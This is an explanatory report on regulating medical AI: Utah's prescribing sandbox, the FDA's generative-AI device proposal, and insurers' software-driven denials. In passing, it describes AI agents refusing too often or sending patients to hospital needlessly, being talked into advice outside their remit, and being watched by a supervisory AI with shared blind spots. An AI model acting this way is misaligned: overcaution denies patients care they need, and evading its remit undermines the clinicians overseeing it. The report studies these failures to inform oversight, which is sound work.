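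Responsibility for mistakes was unclear from the start. The contract preserved patients' right to sue, but Doctronic asserted in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals in the trial. It now says that companies in the sandbox may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must carry insurance or insure themselves. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Mello said that courts have not yet settled who is liable, mostly because few people have brought such cases.

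The division has agreed in the contract not to enforce several licensing standards against a doctor who is only the named prescriber, although the office's FAQ says the standards for the responsible doctors are "untouched". A patient harmed in the second phase could sue, but the doctor named on her prescription might face no disciplinary inquiry into why he never looked at it. She would also depend on Doctronic's logs to prove what happened, since the company doesn't have to keep an ordinary medical record for her.

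Patients consent and use the service voluntarily. The contract requires a notice covering the AI, the use of data and the right to complain, but the notice need not include how often doctors disagree with the software or which licensing rules the state has waived. Public Citizen wants patients to know how far a doctor reviews each case, and objects to terms such as "AI doctor" that suggest a licence. The extent of review is probably the most useful fact to disclose, because it will change between phases while the website may look the same.

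### Extension and expansion

Fierce Healthcare reported that the trial was still in its first phase seven months into the partnership. In late November the office's FAQ still listed October 2026 as the end of the trial, with no mention of an extension being granted. According to the FAQ, the trial would continue only if the office decided to extend it. The contract allows one extension of up to 12 months, while the FAQ allows two. If the agreement has lapsed, so has the waiver, though Doctronic's doctors could presumably still approve renewals under ordinary telehealth law.

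Mello criticised the trial in March for having no plans for independent evaluation or for publishing Doctronic's results. The state has since published results and started an independent review, and its slides list Mello as a member of its advisory group on health AI. The office hasn't reported findings from that review. Those findings matter more than another few months of figures from Doctronic's own doctors.

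Utah has meanwhile allowed other companies to use AI for prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion Health may renew some psychiatric drugs, with a doctor reviewing the first 250 requests. August AI also has a renewal trial. In October Nolla Health announced that it had permission for AI to issue first prescriptions for acne (Lund, 2026, *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*). Officials asked the licensing board to help assess about 40 more proposals. This looks like the "scope creep" that Mello had warned about, in which approval of one narrow use quickly leads to much wider ones. The state approved first prescriptions before it had evidence from any renewal sent without a doctor's approval.

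The acne trial is narrower and has tighter conditions. Nolla may prescribe only low-risk creams and gels, to adults with mild or moderate acne who are not pregnant or breastfeeding. In the first stage, two independent doctors must approve every prescription. The company can apply to move on only if, across hundreds of cases, doctors agree with the software at least 95% of the time and the software misses none of the conditions that should make it stop. After a severe injury, a doctor would again have to review every prescription. Doctronic's software would fail the 95% test if the state used the first doctor's figure of 91%, but pass if it used the combined figure of 97%, so the state will have to specify whose agreement counts.

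## The FDA's proposal to test medical AI as doctors are tested

Utah judges its prescribing software mainly by whether doctors agree with it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorizes medical devices for sale, is considering a broader test for products built on generative AI, which produces text or images. In a discussion paper of 18 August 2026, the FDA suggests testing these products roughly as doctors are tested, with standard tests first and evidence from clinical work afterwards. The paper has 26 questions for the public and makes no rules.

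### How the FDA reviews software today

Federal law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). Billing and scheduling software usually falls outside this definition. Congress also exempted some programs that advise health professionals, if the professional can independently review the basis for the advice. The exemption doesn't cover agents that advise patients directly.

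24x7, a magazine about medical equipment, lists three routes to market for AI devices. Under the first, 510(k), the maker must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The de novo route is for low- or moderate-risk devices with no such equivalent. Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices and usually requires clinical trials.

These routes suit software with a narrow task. If a program looks for bleeding in brain scans, its maker can run it on several hundred scans whose correct answers are known and count the missed bleeds and false alarms. The program also gives the same result every time it analyzes the same scan.

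Suppose a company builds an agent for people with heart failure, whose hearts pump too weakly and whose bodies tend to retain fluid. A patient weighs herself every morning and tells the agent how she feels. A sudden weight gain often means that fluid is building up. A larger dose of her diuretic, a drug that makes the body shed water, may then keep her out of hospital, but too large a dose can harm her kidneys. Just twenty yes-or-no facts about her can combine in more than a million ways, and she may describe swollen feet by writing that her shoes feel tight. The agent may also answer the same message differently on two days.

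A spokesperson for the FDA's parent department told MedTech Dive that the agency has authorised more than 1,500 devices that use AI, but none that use generative AI. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, seems to contradict this. It describes an UpDoc product that the FDA cleared in December 2025, in which a language model handles the conversation and a fixed protocol makes the medical decisions. The two accounts may differ only on whether such a product counts as generative AI.

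Many companies avoid FDA review by building administrative tools that don't require it. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," the lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive.

### Independence and harm

The FDA's possible risk scheme has two axes. The first is how independently a function acts, and Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four levels of independence. At the first level, the heart-failure agent would show the patient her risk of being hospitalized. At the second, it would tell her to take an extra tablet. At the third, it would change her dose under a clinician's supervision, and at the fourth, it would change the dose by itself.

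The second axis is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. The table places four of the FDA's examples on both axes and gives a plausible harm for each.

| Function | How independently it acts | What a wrong output could do |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy | Directs the patient | Limited: a few more days of itching |
| Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital | Directs the patient | Severe: an untreated heart attack |
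| Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat | Acts by itself | Usually modest: side effects, though an allergy could be serious |
| Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke | Acts by itself | Severe: fatal bleeding |

The FDA would classify a function by what it does in practice, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make a firm instruction less directive. It may rank software for patients as riskier than the same software for doctors, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. It would also look at whole conversations, since a chat that begins with general information can end in an instruction.

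Excessive caution counts as a failure too. Suppose 10,000 heart-failure patients report symptoms in a month and 50 of them need emergency care. An agent that sent everyone to hospital would catch all 50 emergencies but send 9,950 people there needlessly.

The scheme is still too vague for a company to plan a study around. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA doesn't specify how much scrutiny devices in each part of the grid would face, or how the grid relates to the agency's three existing risk classes. The grid also doesn't establish whether chest-pain advice is riskier than an automatic antibiotic prescription, since each ranks higher on one axis.

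*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid with the usual practice of weighing the probability of harm against its severity. The grid uses independence in place of probability, because less oversight leaves more errors uncorrected. That is a reasonable starting point, but an agent would still get credit for oversight if the nurse supervising it approved every dose change without reading it.

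### An exam, then supervised practice

The FDA proposes to test medical AI much as medical schools test students, which it calls a competency-based approach. Schools test a sample of a student's knowledge, watch her work under supervision and then trust her with cases she was never tested on. The FDA would examine the finished product as patients or doctors would use it, including its instructions, data sources and safety filters, because a good score for the underlying model alone proves little about the product.

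The first part is benchmarking, or standard tests conducted away from patients. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, describes three basic areas of competence: safety, clinical proficiency, and generalizability (whether performance holds across different patients and conditions). Agents would face further tests. Innolitics counts ten elements in all, and the FDA would choose among them based on the product's use and risk.

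For the heart-failure agent, a safety test might measure how many messages pass before it recognises an emergency, or whether a patient can persuade it to give advice outside its remit. The agent would also lose marks for refusing too often. A test of clinical proficiency might ask for a drug dose for a patient with weak kidneys, or include an impossible body weight to see whether the agent notices. Other tests would repeat a question in different words, accents and dialects. Repetition matters because an agent that gives the right dose on 95% of attempts has a 40% chance of making at least one error in ten attempts.

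The questions in published tests may have been in the model's training data, may have become too easy, or may not resemble real patients' cases. The FDA asks whether independent organisations could keep secret test sets and run part of the examination. It also wants graders, including any language models used as graders, to be independent of both the product's maker and the model's developer.

The second part is clinical confirmation, which could take five forms. The least demanding is to run the product on past patients' records. In a shadow deployment, the product works on live cases, but nobody treating the patient sees its output. Actors can also play patients, or clinicians can judge the product's work on real cases. The most demanding form, which not every product would need, is a prospective study, possibly a randomised trial.

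A shadow deployment could show whether the heart-failure agent would have chosen the same dose as a nurse. But neither it nor a replay of old cases could show how patients and nurses would respond to the agent, so these cheaper forms of confirmation leave some of the main risks untested.

Whether an agent passes also depends on what it is compared with. The FDA's options include a panel of qualified clinicians, a median clinician, and the care a patient would probably get without the device, which may be none. Suppose a specialist nurse makes a serious mistake in 2% of cases, the agent in 4%, and patients left alone in 10%. The agent would fail if compared with the nurse but pass if compared with no care. For a patient with no specialist nearby, the second comparison is the right one. But a hospital could then replace its nurses with the approved agent, and its patients would get worse care.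 If the FDA authorises an agent because patients have no alternative, it should probably restrict where the agent may be used.

Digital Health Insights points out that it is unclear how the "average clinician" standard would fit with legal liability. A patient harmed by a doctor's decision can sue over it, and the doctor could not defend himself by showing that his performance over the year was average.

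The comparison with medical training also has limits. Examiners have long experience of what a doctor who passes can safely do next, but much less experience with language models, which can answer a hard question correctly and then fail an easier one. Lenz sees benchmarking and clinical confirmation as new names for the verification and validation that device makers already do. She thinks the FDA should first have explained how a maker sets design requirements, and therefore pass marks, for a product whose output varies.

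### Less evidence before sale, more afterwards

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a product's benefits and risks before sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. The maker could repeat the benchmark tests on a schedule and after any major change. Independent clinicians could review samples of real conversations. The maker could also watch for drift, a gradual loss of performance as patients, data or the model change.

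Innolitics, which has lobbied for this trade since 2024, argues that a premarket study tests one version of a product on one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. Monitoring continues after launch and catches failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells the engineering work involved, so it has a financial interest in the outcome, but it is right that a premarket study is only a snapshot.

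Monitoring takes a lot of work when serious errors are rare. Suppose 5,000 patients each have one conversation a day with the heart-failure agent, and one conversation in 5,000 contains a serious error. That makes 150,000 conversations and 30 serious errors a month, and the errors reach patients before anyone reviews them. If clinicians review 1% of the conversations, they have only a 26% chance of seeing at least one error. To raise the chance to 95%, they would have to read about 15,000 conversations. At three minutes each, that takes 750 hours a month, or about five full-time reviewers.

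A shadow deployment among 500 patients who already message their nurses every day would produce 15,000 cases in a month without exposing anyone to the agent's advice. The case for the trade is therefore weak for errors that a shadow deployment can find, such as wrong doses. It is much stronger for problems that only real use reveals, such as how patients respond to the agent and how it performs after a change. None of the three kinds of monitoring limits how many patients use the product, so the FDA would do better to combine the trade with a staged release.

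Since 1992 the FDA has approved some drugs for serious diseases on early evidence, on condition that the company confirms the benefit later. Some companies fell years behind on those studies while selling the drugs, and in 2022 Congress let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval. The equivalent for an AI agent would be to require a working monitoring system by the day it launches.

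Lenz notes that earlier FDA guidance allowed postmarket data to settle some remaining questions about whether a device works, but that in her experience the agency has been reluctant to rely on such data. The agency already goes further in a small pilot called TEMPO, in which companies collect data from real patients while exempt from premarket authorisation. One participant, according to MedTech Dive, is Limbic, which provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

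### When the model underneath changes

Most companies that build medical agents will probably pay to use another developer's foundation model, a large general-purpose model that many products share. If that developer updates the model, the heart-failure agent may answer differently even though its own maker changed nothing.

The FDA is considering several levels of control over changes to medical AI, from a note in the maker's own quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. A predetermined change control plan falls between these. The maker describes future changes and how it will test them in its original application, and can then make those changes without applying again. This works well for changes the maker plans. A plan can also set out what to test when someone else changes the model, but the maker can run those tests only if it finds out about the change.

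Innolitics has proposed running the same tests every night to detect silent updates. With 2,000 stored cases, the maker would notice a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4%, which would add about 40 errors, but would almost certainly miss a rise in serious errors from one in 5,000 to one in 2,500, which would add less than half an error on average. The maker could also pay to keep an old version of the model, but only while the developer supports it.

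Another idea is a voluntary master file, in which a developer would give the FDA confidential information about its model, such as where the training data came from, how the model fails on health questions and whether the developer promises notice of updates. Makers of medical products could refer to the file with the developer's permission. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, compares this to a gel capsule manufacturer that gives its recipe to the FDA but not to the drug companies that buy the capsules.

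As Innolitics notes, a file would not authorise the model. The maker would still have to prove that its own product is safe. The FDA recognises that developers have little incentive to disclose anything. Medical products may be a small part of a developer's business, so a contract with the developer may protect patients more than the file would, if the maker is large enough to negotiate one.

### What the FDA asks about agents

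The FDA discusses agents separately but doesn't propose separate rules for them. Some agents may not be medical devices. For those that are, the agency asks whether extra testing or oversight is needed when an agent plans several steps, uses outside tools and leaves fewer opportunities for human review.

The proposed agent tests check whether a system keeps its plan within safe limits, detects when a tool has failed, and stops for a person before an irreversible action. Suppose the heart-failure agent requests the patient's latest potassium result from a laboratory system and gets one from last year. A conversation test wouldn't reveal the problem, because the agent's reply could still sound sensible. The examiner has to give the agent an outdated result on purpose and see whether it checks the date.

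The FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring, and how anyone should test the supervisor.

### More than 500 comments

The comment period closed on 19 October. RAPS's *GenAI*, from a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports more than 500 comments with competing advice.

Businesses broadly like the grid. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), which draws on device makers, model developers and others, supports the two axes but asks the FDA to refine them. It warns that bad calibration "in either direction" could delay patients' access to useful tools or discourage investment.

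The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, also wants oversight to vary with risk, and in its comment it calls for rules that protect patients while supporting responsible innovation. Elsewhere, the AMA draws a firm line between AI as a tool that supports care and the practice of medicine. An agent that changes doses by itself crosses that line, but the FDA's grid includes such agents.

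Doctors and hospitals also don't want to answer for products they can't inspect. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups asked the FDA to make developers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate the tools. They are right about the model's general failings, but a hospital that connects the heart-failure agent to an out-of-date medication list creates a danger the maker may never see. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well and hospitals should vet them and use them responsibly.

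Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, which represents young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots, including those not marketed for health. The FDA defines a device by its maker's intended use, so a general chatbot can give the same advice as the heart-failure agent without any review. Strict tests for medical products could push patients towards untested chatbots if approved products are late or expensive.

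### Does the FDA have the power?

The FDA's paper isn't meant to address whether these approaches need new legal authority, according to *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA web page that introduces it. Lenz thinks the premarket ideas fit existing procedures but the postmarket ones may need new authority. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls the need for legislation an unanswered question. If lawyers doubt that the FDA can enforce monitoring after sale, the agency has a strong reason not to give up evidence before sale in exchange for it.

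A deeper concern is that software that does a doctor's work could fall under both federal and state regulation. The FDA regulates products, while the states license and discipline doctors. A competency test blurs that division because it resembles a licensing exam. The FDA might find the heart-failure agent safe enough to sell, but a state could still forbid software to prescribe.

Device makers have been less keen on new legislation. In January 2025 their trade group AdvaMed said the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its review pathways (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). In October 2026 a senator released a draft bill that would give the FDA new authority over AI, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. If Congress passed it, the bill could settle the question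 of the agency's authority.

Guidance may take years. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance after that. But the agency accepted the first change control plans in 2020, before Congress had explicitly authorised them, so the first rules for medical agents may also come from decisions on individual products. The agency's leadership is also unsettled. Sara Brenner is its third head in 2026, after Kyle Diamantas resigned as acting commissioner, effective 4 December (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*).

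### ADVOCATE and an AI that watches an AI

A federal research programme may give the FDA an early test case. In January 2026 the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health announced ADVOCATE, which will fund teams to develop AI agents for cardiovascular care. The teams are to build agents that look after people with heart failure between appointments, and a supervisory AI that monitors them. The programme has an outside evaluator and aims for FDA authorisation, whereas Utah relied on a state waiver. The potential benefit is large because nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist.

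Unlike human reviewers, a supervisory AI can read every conversation. Suppose it monitors the agent with 150,000 conversations and 30 serious errors a month, catching 90% of the errors and wrongly flagging 1% of the sound conversations. It would flag about 1,527 conversations a month, 27 of them with serious errors. Nurses could check them all in about 76 hours. If they read the same number chosen at random each month, they would find a serious error only about once every three months. The supervisor can also prevent harm by holding back a dose change until a nurse has reviewed it.

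But only one flag in 57 marks a real error, so nurses may develop alert fatigue. The 90% catch rate is also optimistic if the supervisor and the agent run on the same foundation model or learned from similar data. If half of the agent's errors come from weaknesses that the supervisor shares, and the supervisor catches only 30% of those, it catches 60% of errors overall and misses 12 serious ones a month. Using a different model should help, though two models can still have the same gap in medical knowledge.

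Neither system can account for what is missing from the record. If the patient has stopped taking her tablets and doesn't mention it, the agent may raise her dose and the supervisor may detect no error in its reasoning. A nurse on the phone might hear that she is short of breath, or ask her how many tablets are left in the bottle.

A good supervisor is also hard to check. If it catches 27 of the 30 errors, the other three are among the more than 148,000 conversations it passed as sound. Reviewers would have to read about 94,000 of those to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Evaluators can test the supervisor with planted errors, but these may be easier to spot than real ones, so evaluators also need evidence from outside both systems, such as how patients' hospital admissions and blood tests compare with those of similar patients who don't use the agent.

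Someone must also be responsible for the supervisor's decisions. If it blocks a dose increase that a patient needs, she may end up in hospital. A supervisor that can block treatment is arguably making medical decisions itself, in which case the FDA would have to examine it along with the agent.

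## Health insurers' automated decisions and the human reviewer

Several of the rules described so far depend on a person to catch the software's mistakes. American health insurance has relied on such reviewers for longer than most fields. Many states have long required a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds, and insurers have used software to prepare those refusals for more than a decade. Lawsuits and leaked records give some idea of how doctors carried out these reviews.

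### Where software enters a coverage decision

Under prior authorisation, an insurer pays for a treatment only if the doctor gets its approval first. Suppose a 70-year-old man has back pain and his doctor recommends a steroid injection into the spine. The clinic sends the insurer a diagnosis code and some notes. The insurer compares them with its coverage policy, which might require six weeks of physiotherapy first, and then approves the request, asks for more information or refuses because the injection is not "medically necessary". Insurers also review claims after treatment, when a refusal can leave the patient to pay for care already received.

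Software can extract the facts from the notes, compare them with the policy, approve requests that match, recommend refusing the rest and draft the letter. An AI agent could do all of this and also send the letter. Of these steps, laws usually reserve only the refusal for a person.

*Where prior authorization stands*, an article from Becker's, reports that in 2025 insurers denied 12% of prior authorization requests in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government's Medicare insurance for older people. They denied 18% in the plans people buy on public marketplaces.

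### What California reserves for a doctor

California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect on 1 January 2025. It forbids software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical question, may make that decision. They must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history. Software that assists them may not rely solely on data about groups of patients.

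*Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), guidance from the California Department of Insurance, treats algorithms and "other software" the same way as AI, so the law covers even a fixed list of approved codes. Proskauer, a law firm, notes that the law also applies to insurers' contractors. But federal law exempts Medicare Advantage and employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves from most state insurance rules. Such employers cover more than 60% of Americans with insurance through work.

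Lawyers disagree on whether software may approve a request alone. Brown and Grimm (2025) write in *Healthcare AI 2025* that a clinician must make any determination of medical necessity, including one that leads to an approval. The ban on software, however, mentions only denying, delaying and modifying care. Reading the ban to allow automatic approvals seems better for patients, since they benefit most from the software when it approves a request instantly.

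According to the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), earlier California law already gave these decisions to licensed clinicians. SB 1120 adds limits on the software and specifies what the clinician must consider, but it sets no minimum review time. Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed related laws in 2025. Arizona's 2025 law comes closest to defining a real review, because it requires a medical director to examine each denial individually and prohibits relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

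### Medicare pays contractors for denials

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, rarely required prior authorisation until 1 January 2026, when the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) started a six-year pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Those states have 6.4 million people in Medicare, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model*. The pilot covers treatments that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including some spinal injections.

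Six technology companies review the requests and may use AI to do so. A clinician must review every denial. A clinic can still treat the patient without submitting a request, but a contractor then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, contractors earn money for each request they deny. CMS takes the average Medicare spending on that service in the region, applies a discount and the contractor's payment rate, and adjusts the result for quality. The digital-rights group EFF puts the contractors' share at up to 20% of the savings, so denying a $1,000 treatment could earn a contractor up to $200, while approving it earns nothing.

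CMS has tried to offset this incentive. A contractor gets no payment for a denial that is later overturned. Clinics may resubmit a request as often as they like, at the contractor's expense, and CMS audits decisions and can end a contract. But records that EFF obtained by suing CMS show that poor quality scores cut the payment by only 5–10%. If, for example, a contractor with poor scores earns $180 for a wrong denial that stands and spends $60 on the review and any resubmissions, wrong denials remain profitable on average unless clinics get at least two thirds of them reversed.

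Appeals do little to raise that share. A clinic can appeal only after it has performed the treatment and billed for it, so it risks not being paid (DLA Piper, 2026). The law firm adds that earlier Medicare audits, in which CMS also paid auditors a share of what they recovered, led to so many denials that a backlog of appeals built up. CMS could remove the incentive to deny by paying a flat fee per request. Hanson notes in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS already pays its regular claims contractors for the cost of their reviews.

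### The pilot's first months

Use of the targeted treatments fell soon after WISeR began. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) summarises a study that compared health records from the six pilot states with trends elsewhere. In the first half of 2026, patients in those states received 15% fewer spinal steroid injections than expected and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted treatments. Levin-Scherz's *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (2026) adds that use of untargeted treatments did not change significantly, which makes it more likely that the pilot caused the fall.

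The records also included patients outside Medicare. If people in the pilot normally received half the injections and everyone else's care stayed the same, a 15% fall overall would mean a 30% fall among people in the pilot. The gap between the pilot states and the rest narrowed after the first three months, so some of the early fall may have come from delayed injections.

Hannah Neprash, the study's lead author, said the researchers can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The number of denials doesn't answer that question either. EFF's records show that two contractors denied more than 20,000 requests in three months, and that one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. A high denial rate could mean that contractors are stopping wasteful care, as CMS hopes, or denying requests to earn fees, as critics suspect. To distinguish between these explanations, independent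 doctors could review a random sample of denials and approvals without knowing the contractor's decision.

The evidence of delay is clearer. Contractors were supposed to answer within three days, but one request waited 83 days. In February CMS told the New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to have within about two weeks. Hanson cautions that CMS's letters to the contractors don't establish that anyone lost necessary care. The contractors largely blamed a rushed start. One of them, Innovaccer, had warned CMS a month before launch that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request until the software was ready.

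*Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports that Democrats in Congress asked CMS in June for data on denials. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. The temporary spending law that keeps the pilot running expires on 11 December 2026.

### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

A rule that a clinician must review every denial protects patients only if the clinician has time to read each case. Suppose an insurer's software recommends 1,000 denials a day. Reviewing them for ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, or a day's work for 21 full-time doctors, while one doctor spending two seconds on each would finish in about half an hour. In either case, the insurer could truthfully say that a doctor had reviewed every denial.

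The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, a large insurer, had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents. That is about 100 hours of review in total. Spending ten minutes on each claim would have taken 50,000 hours, or about 145 doctors working full time for those two months. A former Cigna doctor described signing off 50 denials in ten seconds.

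The system, PxDx, needed no AI. It checked each claim against a list that matched tests with diagnoses, and sent mismatches to a doctor to sign. Before PxDx, Cigna had often paid small claims without question, because a proper denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, and estimated that this would deny 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. Denying those claims by the old method would have cost more than it saved. By making denials cheaper, PxDx changed which claims were worth denying, as well as how fast Cigna denied them.

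Cigna disputes this account in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit brought by patients in California. It calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says that PxDx speeds up approvals, and that its doctors could work efficiently because coverage policies already reflected the scientific evidence. Cigna has also said that PxDx reviews take place after treatment, so nobody goes without care.

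Insurers need a doctor to catch the claims that are exceptions to a policy, and the doctor can't tell which those are without opening the patient's file. Ten minutes with the file may add nothing if the policy is right and the claim plainly falls outside it.

The court dismissed the patients' main claim, for the benefits themselves, because nothing in their plans barred a system like PxDx. It let them argue that Cigna breached its duties to plan members and broke California's unfair competition law. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Under the dates both sides proposed in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), they would argue until March 2027 over whether the patients can sue as a class. The court has set the trial for 30 November 2027.

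### The dispute over nH Predict

UnitedHealth, another large insurer, faces a lawsuit over nH Predict, software that predicts how many days of care patients need after leaving hospital. It compares each patient with a database of about six million others. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and another family sued in November 2023, alleging that the company let the tool override doctors.

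UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum denies this and says that the tool helps staff plan care and that qualified physicians decide on coverage, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. Federal Medicare law blocked several of the families' claims. The surviving claims rest on UnitedHealth's policy documents, which promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

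News reports often say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) traces the figure to the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed but that only 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 1,000 denials, that means two appeals and roughly two reversals, and no one knows how many of the other 998 were correct. People probably appeal when their case is strong, so 90% likely overstates the error rate. But the low appeal rate doesn't show that the other denials were right, since many of these patients are old and ill and may find it hard to appeal.

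In March 2026 a judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the tool, its projected savings and the performance reviews of staff who worked on these claims. Some of the records go back to 2017, two years before UnitedHealth started using the tool, so the families can compare denials before and after. A Senate investigation had found that the company's denial rate for such care more than doubled after 2019.

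The case is far from a verdict. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) sets a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the families to ask to sue as a class, and a trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027. In their *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the families argue that customers overpaid for insurance that promised decisions by doctors. UnitedHealth wants to argue that customers can't challenge rates they paid under a federal filing system, a defence the families say it raised more than a year too late.

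### What experiments show about reviewers

Reviewers can miss errors even when they have time and good intentions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

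Suppose 50 of the insurer's 1,000 recommended denials each day are wrong. Reviewers who caught errors as often as the most experienced radiologists would stop 23 of them, leaving 27 patients a day with a wrongful denial. This is a rough estimate, because reading a mammogram differs from applying a coverage policy. The real number could well be higher. About a quarter of the suggestions in the experiment were wrong, whereas an insurer's reviewer might see only one wrong recommendation in 20 and check less carefully.

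In another experiment, 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026).

Training does not seem to be enough to keep doctors from being misled by wrong AI advice. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. All of them had completed 20 hours of training in AI. Half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and they scored 73%. The other half, whose advice had no errors, scored 85%. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the training helped.

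Explanations from the software have also helped less than hoped. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with respiratory failure. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11 percentage points from a baseline of 73%, and showing them images of what the model had relied on did not significantly reduce that drop.

More time may limit the harm from wrong AI advice without preventing it. When Rosbach and colleagues (2025) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, the experts abandoned 7% of their initially correct estimates after receiving wrong AI advice. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

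The most promising remedy is to make people decide before they see the software's answer. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that this and similar measures reduced overreliance among 199 online participants more than explanations did, although participants disliked the measures. In a 2025 trial by Everett and colleagues with 70 American doctors, those who recorded their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's opinion scored about 82%, compared with 85% for those who saw the AI's opinion first and 75% for those without AI. The AI's opinions contained no planted errors, so the trial shows only that making an independent judgement first reduces accuracy only slightly when the AI is good.

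An insurer could hide the software's recommendation until the reviewer has made a decision and written down the main reason. Doing this for a random 100 of its 1,000 daily cases would take about 17 hours of reviewers' time and show how often doctors disagree with the software when it hasn't influenced them. Utah judged its prescribing software by whether doctors agreed with it after the fact, which can't show this.

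### What reviewers are punished for

Employers also influence reviewers' decisions. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases each had cleared. Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry, describes internal documents from the subsidiary behind nH Predict that set a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the software's prediction. Staff who missed the target risked discipline.

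A reviewer who fears punishment for approving too much has a reason to deny even when she thinks the patient is probably entitled to care. Let q be her estimate of the chance that the request is valid, and suppose a wrong approval and a wrong denial carry the same penalty. Her employer notices every wrong approval, but notices a wrong denial only with probability a, when the patient appeals. Approving is safer for her only if

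1 − q < a × q

Cigna estimated that 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. If a wrong denial is therefore only 5% as likely to be caught as a wrong approval, a reviewer who wants to avoid being caught in a mistake should approve a request only if she is more than 95% sure that it is valid. If the insurer also had independent doctors check a random half of all denials, the relative chance of catching a wrong denial would rise to about 50%, and her threshold would fall to 67%. The threshold would fall to 50% only if the insurer looked for wrong denials as thoroughly as for wrong approvals.

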